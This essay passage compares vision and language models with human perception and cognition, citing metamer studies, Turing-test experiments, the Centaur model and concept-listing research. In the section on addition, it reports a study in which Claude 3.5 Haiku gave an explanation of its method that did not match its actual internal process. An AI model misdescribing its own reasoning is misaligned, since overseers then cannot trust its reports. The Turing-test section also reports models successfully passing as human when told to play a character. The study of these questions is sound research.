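
- How well a network's units predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex. This rose until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and could explain about half of the variation in the neurons' activity. More accurate networks then did worse.
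- How well the units predict which part of a picture makes those neurons fire. The same reversal occurred, and a network from 2023 with better than human accuracy did no better than a small one from 2019.
- How far people and networks rely on the same parts of a picture. People marked the important parts in an online game, and the researchers calculated which pixels most affected each network's decision. The best match was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and agreement dropped sharply among more accurate networks.

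The highly accurate networks seem to use clues that people ignore, including backgrounds and watermarks. The networks became less human-like as they became more capable. This trend fits the claim that a machine without fine neural detail would have an alien mind, but the missing detail can't explain it, because the older, more human-like networks had no more biological detail than the newer ones.

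Other researchers emphasise what networks and brains have in common. A 2024 study by Ev Fedorenko's team at MIT, described in Quanta Magazine, found that different artificial networks can develop activity that resembles both one another's and the brain's. The researchers call this "universality of representation".

Feather and colleagues took each network's metamers, images made to produce the same responses in that network as a natural image, and showed them to other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard network, and those they did recognise were mostly ones that people recognised too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes images made to match several networks at once, which can look natural and recognisable even when they match only the late layers. So networks seem to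 share a good deal with one another and with us, and much of what looks alien is peculiar to a single network. A general effect of leaving out neural detail should instead push all the networks away from people in the same direction, since they all lack the same things.

The measures themselves are also in dispute. Linsley and colleagues cite *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, 2022) when they ask whether deep networks are the right way to model vision at all. One reason for doubt is that a network can predict a neuron's activity without working as the neuron does. In ordinary photographs, banana-shaped things are usually yellow. A unit that responds to yellow could therefore predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the shape, and we would find the difference only by showing them both a blue banana.

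The standard method makes this more likely, because researchers first fit a formula that converts the network's activity into the neuron's. Like the trained interface that let a worm's neurons make a fly's body walk, the formula can produce a match that is little evidence of how either system works. Feather and colleagues compared these brain-similarity scores with how well people recognised each network's metamers, and found no reliable relationship. Similarly, in Dapello and colleagues' data, the V1 model predicted real neurons about equally well with and without noise, but was far easier to fool without it.

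Comparing errors avoids that problem but has one of its own. Researchers often use a number called error consistency, which measures how often two viewers are both right or both wrong about the same picture, beyond what we would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a network each identify 80% of a set of pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance predicts.

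*LAION-C* (2025) found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for modern networks compared with people on heavily distorted pictures. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people's errors matched other people's more closely than those of almost any network. This is good evidence of a real difference. But as *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains, a network's score must fall towards 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. If the person in the example is right 80% of the time and the network 98%, the highest possible κ is about 0.15, even if the person also gets wrong every picture the network gets wrong. A low score might therefore mean only that the network is better at the task.

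That limit can't explain the decline that Linsley and colleagues found, because none of their three measures counts mistakes. Their comparison of important image regions has a different weakness, because people marked the regions they thought would help someone else recognise the object, and their own visual systems may use different ones.

### Training networks to see as we do

Linsley and colleagues also showed that the decline is reversible. They trained networks to name objects correctly and to rely on the parts of each picture that people had marked. This training made the networks better at predicting the activity of monkeys' neurons, and the adversarial changes that fooled them became more like changes that would matter to a person. The team changed what the networks learned from without making their units more complex.

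Another approach trains networks on people's judgements of similarity. A researcher can show people three objects, ask which is the odd one out, and adjust a network until it makes the same choices. Such training could teach a network that a dog is more like a fish than like a rug, even if the dog and the rug share a colour and texture. Burgert and colleagues cite work by Lukas Muttenthaler and others, who argue that how well a network matches human concepts depends more on what it learns from than on its size.

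Babies' sight is blurry at first, with weak contrast and colour, and sharpens as they grow. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet* reports on networks trained on pictures that followed a similar progression. These networks relied on shape more than any earlier network on record and coped better with corrupted and adversarial pictures. The improvement came from imitating how human sight develops, without imitating the cells involved in seeing.

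These results weaken the case that artificial vision is strange because it lacks neural detail, since changes in training have removed much of the strangeness, but they don't rule it out. Every network that Feather and colleagues tested had late-stage metamers that were harder to recognise than natural images, and nobody has trained a network of biologically detailed neurons at this scale to see whether it would do better. Fine detail might account for some of the remaining difference, or better training might remove that too.

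A mind also involves much more than seeing. These studies measure one narrow kind of behaviour, the pattern of errors, along with some of the networks' inner workings. A network that labels photographs has no motives to compare with ours, because its training supplies its only goal, and labelling a picture correctly is not evidence that it experiences anything. SM, the patient who was not afraid of spiders, could presumably have labelled photographs of them as well as anyone. Similarly, even if a network matched people on every picture, mistakes included, we would not know what a machine built around it would want.

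## Language models compared with human psychology

Researchers can ask a language model about almost anything, so they can compare it with people on far more than eyesight. Engineers train these models mainly to predict the next word in an enormous collection of mostly human-written text, then adjust them by rewarding good answers.

The design of language models owes little to the brain, although they store what they learn in the strengths of connections, as brains do. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* explains that engineers replaced networks whose signals loop back, as many of the brain's do, with the transformer, which has no such loops. A transformer also has no activity that continues by itself and no sense of time. In the article's example, ChatGPT could not wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it ran a separate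 program.

A language model has no ion channels, neuromodulators, body or childhood, so almost nothing except its training data could make it human-like. Any resemblance to people is therefore evidence of how much human data can do without the biology. Differences are harder to interpret because any combination of the missing features could cause them.

### French's rating games

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) agreed that a machine able to pass would be intelligent, but he thought the test could detect only humanlike intelligence. He imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Its philosophers agree that a machine can certainly fly if observers can't tell it from a seagull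 on radar. Helicopters and jets would fail this test because they don't fly like seagulls. In the same way, an extremely intelligent machine could fail Turing's test because it doesn't answer as a human would.

French's reasons for expecting machines to fail go like this:

1. Over a lifetime, people build up a huge network of associations between concepts, most of it below awareness.
2. The strength of each association depends on what people have experienced and on the bodies they experienced it with.
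3. Ordinary questions draw on these associations, so no rule could keep such questions out of the test.
4. Nobody could program all the associations into a machine.
5. So a machine that hasn't lived as a human will give itself away if the judge asks enough questions.

French's rating games put this into practice. The day before the test, the judge asks a group of people to rate invented names from 0 to 10, such as "Flugblogs" for a breakfast cereal or "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear. She then asks the two candidates the same questions and picks as the human the one whose ratings are closer to the group's average. French thinks that "Flugblogs" is an awful name for a cereal because it brings to mind words like "ugly" and "blob", but that "Flugly" suits a teddy bear because it also brings to mind "snugly" and "cuddly". Another version of the game uses everyday words and asks, for example,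 how good pens are as weapons or dry leaves as hiding places.

This argument is about a missing history and body more than missing neural detail. French describes a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would have all our ion channels, but it would experience cycling, crawling and wearing long trousers so differently that a judge could detect the difference in its answers. French restated his view in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), writing that only something with a human life and an essentially human body could pass a rigorous test.

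The computer scientist Peter Turney disputed the fourth step. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), he argued that a computer could find the associations in what people write, and he tried this with a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. To rate "Flugly" for a teddy bear, he calculated what share of the pages containing both "teddy" and "bear" had a word beginning with "Flu" within ten words of "bear". He did the same for the other names, rated the lowest share 1 and the highest 10, and placed the remaining one proportionally between them.

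| "Flugly" as a name for | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | All matching pages | Share | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 0.008% | 1 |
| An accountant in a film | 4 | 21,682 | 0.018% | 2 |
| A teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 0.083% | 10 |

French would have put the three names in the same order. But the single page behind the actress's rating was about an advertising campaign for milk, and it matched because it contained the word "Fluid". The program reached a human-like answer partly by accident, not by finding the name ugly. Turney also checked his results only with an informal survey. His main point has held up better than his method, because language models have since learned from text a great deal that French thought could be learned only by living a human life.

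*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models with something close to French's game. In an earlier experiment, 60 Italian speakers had seen a real word, such as the Italian for "alcoholism", and chosen which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", was closer to it in meaning. Chen and colleagues put the same 50 questions to five models and counted how often each model's answer matched an individual person's. People disagreed a lot. A question with the average amount of disagreement would split them about 71% to 29%, so even a program that always chose the more popular answer would match individuals only about 70% of the time.

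GPT-4o, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 matched people on 48.5% to 56.1% of trials, which was not reliably better than guessing. Minerva-7B, a small model trained with Italian as a main language, reached 58.8% with one of its two prompts. The four larger models scored a little higher, up to 59.7%, when matching an invented word to one of two real words.

These models' results do not clearly support French, because a much simpler program called fastText matched people 66.3% of the time, and it has no body or human life either. FastText learns from text and represents a word by all the short strings of letters in it. It had some advantage, because the original experiment used it to select the invented words. But language models also have a handicap, because they receive text in chunks that depend on how often strings of letters occur, which may hide the parts that people respond to. GPT-4o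 receives the invented word "mesetta" as "mes" and "etta", and "etta" is a real Italian ending for small things. But it receives "silargloipe" as four fragments that suggest little to an Italian.

Chen and colleagues think these chunks, or a shortage of Italian in the training data, may explain the poor results. Both are part of what goes into the network, and engineers could change either without adding any biology. *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports that when researchers asked a model to invent words that sounded like their meanings, Czech and German speakers could partly understand them. These models are no longer new, so later ones may do better at French's game.

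### Recent Turing tests

Models have done much better with ordinary conversation. In the experiments that Jones and Bergen (2026) describe in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, a judge chatted by text with a person and a model at the same time, then decided which was the person. The judges and their human partners were 126 students and 158 people recruited online. A further 205 people took part in a version with longer conversations. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, gives the results:

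| Model | Instructions | Length of conversation | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a character | 5 minutes | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 5 minutes | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Play a character | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-5 | Play a character | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Play a character | 15 minutes | 56% |

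Judges chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time in the shorter conversations and 17% in the longer ones, so they were not just guessing.

The character was an introverted young person who knew a lot about internet culture and slang. Telling GPT-4.5 to play this person doubled its success without changing any connections in the network. Its human-like behaviour was therefore a role it could play, and it behaved quite differently with basic instructions. If it had told a judge that it hated parties, that would have been the character's preference, so we can learn almost nothing from such tests about whether a model has motives of its own, human or otherwise.

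Bergen suspected that models can appear human but are less able to work out what that takes (UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*). A later experiment suggests that newer models can do both. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same test description that human participants received and asked it to write its own instructions for playing the human. They expected it to fail because the test was in Finnish, which has much less training text available than English. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model and three were undecided.

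The Finnish judges did worst when they relied on style, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person and the model wrote it well. They did slightly better when they relied on memories, tastes and feelings. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the facts and slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. French would have predicted this, because fear on a rock face is hard to learn about from reading. But that test was in 2025, and a current model might be able to describe the fear convincingly too.

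These results don't refute French, because the judges mostly made small talk and nobody compared the candidates' answers with a poll. A more careful comparison can still find differences. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected people's and models' answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. They then showed pairs of answers, one by a person and one by a model, to 3,824 human judges.

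Some human judges compared a person's answer with a model's and had to pick the human one. They scored 1.10 against GPT-4 but only 0.27 against GPT-5, on a scale where 0 means guessing. A simple statistical program that measured features such as length, typing errors and punctuation still identified the source in 93% of the GPT-5 pairs, compared with 98% for GPT-4. GPT-5 scored about 2 on the judges' scale when it acted as the judge. The human judges had therefore missed real differences, and a model can pass a Turing test while still writing in a recognisably non-human way. But these differences were shallow. Dense punctuation and few typing errors are hardly signs of an alien mind, and instructions might remove both.

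Imitating a particular person may be harder than sounding human in general. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave a model access to ten years of one researcher's messages, then had both the model and the researcher chat with 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues. The friends and colleagues picked the real researcher in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to show whether they could do better than chance. The paper also cites a much larger project, with 19 studies, in which models received a person's answers to more than 500 questions and then predicted that person's other responses. The correlation between the predicted and real responses was only about 0.20, where 1 would be perfect.

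### Centaur

Conversation is a loose test of human psychology because a judge notices only some of what a model does. Psychologists prefer controlled experiments, in which they can record exactly what each person chooses and when that choice is wrong. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected data from 160 such experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. They wrote out each experiment in ordinary language, including the instructions and every choice. Then they trained a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict each person's next choice, and called the resulting model Centaur.

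Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it had not been trained on better than existing psychological models did, although researchers had designed many of those models for a particular kind of task. It still predicted people's choices when researchers changed the story in a familiar task from choosing between spaceships to look for treasure to one about magic carpets. It also did well when they added a third option to a gambling game that had offered two, and when they tested it in a new area, logical reasoning. After the training, the network's internal activity matched recordings of human brain activity more closely than it had before.

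This is some of the best evidence that human data can produce human-like behaviour without neural detail. Centaur's errors matter as much as its successes here, because its training rewarded it for predicting people's bad choices as well as their good ones. But most of the participants were educated Westerners, and Binz himself said that other researchers needed to validate the model, as Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*.

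Critics soon found signs that Centaur predicts people's answers without reaching them as people do. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with a command to always give one particular answer. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a memory test on which people can usually repeat about seven digits, and it repeated as many as 256.

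A program could predict choices this well without sharing the process behind them. Suppose people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and stay with their previous choice 75% of the time, because they have usually found the machine that pays more. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 75% of the time without using any information about payouts. If the experimenter secretly swaps the payouts, people will lose a few times and switch, while the program will keep predicting that they stay. Centaur is far more sophisticated than this program and can use information about rewards, but its accuracy on ordinary trials can't establish that it uses that information the way people do.

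The memory result reveals more about the missing biology. People forget digits because of how their brains store them. A transformer doesn't have this problem because it can look back at every digit in the text it has received. Centaur might learn to predict that people forget after about seven digits if its training included enough examples, but it would be imitating a limit it doesn't have.

### One way to add and another way to explain it

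Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it reaches an answer. In 2025, a team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, while the other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave the correct answer, 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but it is not the one the network had used. The model probably learned to explain sums from people's written explanations and developed its method of adding separately, because that method helped it predict the right numbers.

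People also misdescribe their own thinking. Someone who adds 36 and 59 at a glance may say, out of habit, that they carried the 1. Zhao and colleagues measured this mismatch by asking human judges and GPT-5 why they thought an answer came from a person or a model, then comparing their reasons with the features that predicted their judgements. GPT-5's reasons matched only partly. The human judges were worse at telling the two kinds of answer apart but comparatively better at saying what had guided them.

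The same doubt applies when a language model describes its motives or feelings, and those descriptions are harder to check than its account of how it added the two numbers.

### Concepts that differ from people's

The Claude and GPT models in the studies so far are no longer the latest, but *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, May 2026) included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among its 21 models. It studied abstract concepts such as justice and art. In an earlier experiment, people read nearly 300 such words and listed whatever properties or situations came to mind. Someone who reads "art" might think of a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. The researchers gave the models the same task and sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, inner feelings, social life, and associations with other words.

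The models listed far more word associations than people did and far fewer feelings. The researchers also checked whether each model used a category for the same words as people did, for example whether it listed mostly feelings for a concept that reminded people mostly of feelings. Two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97 on this measure. The correlation with people was 0.30 for GPT-5.4, 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.38 for the best of the 21 models. Bigger models did not do reliably better.

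The gap was much smaller when the researchers asked the models directly. When given a word and asked a question such as how strongly it relates to emotion, the best model gave ratings that correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with about 0.87 between groups of people. On these questions, bigger models did better. So the models have learned which concepts people connect with emotion, but they don't mention these connections unprompted as people do. Testing them only with direct questions would make their concepts seem nearly human.

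The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people. Unlike many of the vision networks' oddities, this shared difference could be a general effect of missing neural detail. But it could also come from training, because the models share much of their training text and go through similar later stages of training. Versions that had not yet gone through those later stages were moderately closer to people, despite having no more neural detail, so part of the gap comes from how companies turn a model into an assistant.

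Some of the remaining differences between language models and people may arise because the models lack senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and older models represent about 4,442 concepts. According to The Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the models were most like people for features that don't depend on the senses or movement, and least like them for features to do with movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images, were closer to people than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned only from text. The models trained on images were also newer, which may account for some of the improvement. If the images did help, they made the models more human-like without making their artificial neurons any more detailed.

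### Human-like minds or good imitations

Someone who doubts that neural detail matters can take these results as evidence that a mind is human mostly because of the content it learns, and that text contains a surprising amount of that content. A network with almost nothing in common with a brain talks like a person, predicts people's mistakes in experiments, and rates concepts much as people do. On this view, the remaining differences should shrink as models learn from more kinds of human data.

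On the opposite reading, these systems have learned to produce human answers by non-human means, much as the digital sphinx walked like a fly without a fly's nervous system. They match people in situations the training data cover and diverge in others. Centaur's memory, the mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds and how it explains adding, and the concepts that models produce without guidance all fit this reading.

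To separate these readings, researchers need a situation that people have not written about. Suppose they invent a card game with unfamiliar rules and find that people play it well until they have to remember six cards, when they start confusing the middle ones. The researchers keep the results private and have a language model play the game without telling it to imitate anyone. If it makes the same mistakes at the same point, and several other new games give similar results, it has probably learned something closer to human thinking than to a stock of human answers. If it plays perfectly with 50 cards, or fails in ways that no person does, its resemblance to people depends on familiar material. The researchers could then tell it to play like a person. If it made the human mistakes only after that instruction, it would be imitating human limits that it does not have.

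Even a clear failure in the card game wouldn't show that missing neural detail caused it. To test that, researchers would have to train two networks with the same general plan on the same human data, give only one of them realistic neurons, and see whether it responded to new situations more as people do.

Training on human data can clearly make a language model converse like a person, and in many experiments it can also produce human-like errors. But current evidence on the models' inner workings mostly suggests that they imitate people by other means. There is little evidence either way about motives or experience, because a model that learns from human descriptions of wanting and feeling will produce similar descriptions whether or not its mind resembles a human one.

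### Machines that learn without human text

Language models are weak evidence about a brain-like machine that learns as an animal does, by moving a body around and responding to rewards. Language models became human-like by copying the words of millions of people. The machine would not start with those words, so it couldn't become human-like in the same way, and a chatbot's friendliness doesn't prove that the machine would be friendly. If Byrnes is right, the machine's motives would depend mainly on the rewards its builders chose.

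The strange features of language models may not carry over to a brain-like machine either. Some come from reading text in chunks, from being able to look back at everything in a conversation, or from training to be a helpful assistant. A machine with the brain's general plan would have feedback loops and need to remember things as they happened, so it might forget a long list of digits much as people do, even if its neurons were very simple.

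A brain-like machine that learned to see, move and talk among people, and then read what they had written, would have both human data and some of the experience that the data leave out. If it had ever been in danger of falling, it might understand a climber's description of fear better than a language model does. But it would have to care about falling, and reading about other people's fear might not be enough to make it care.
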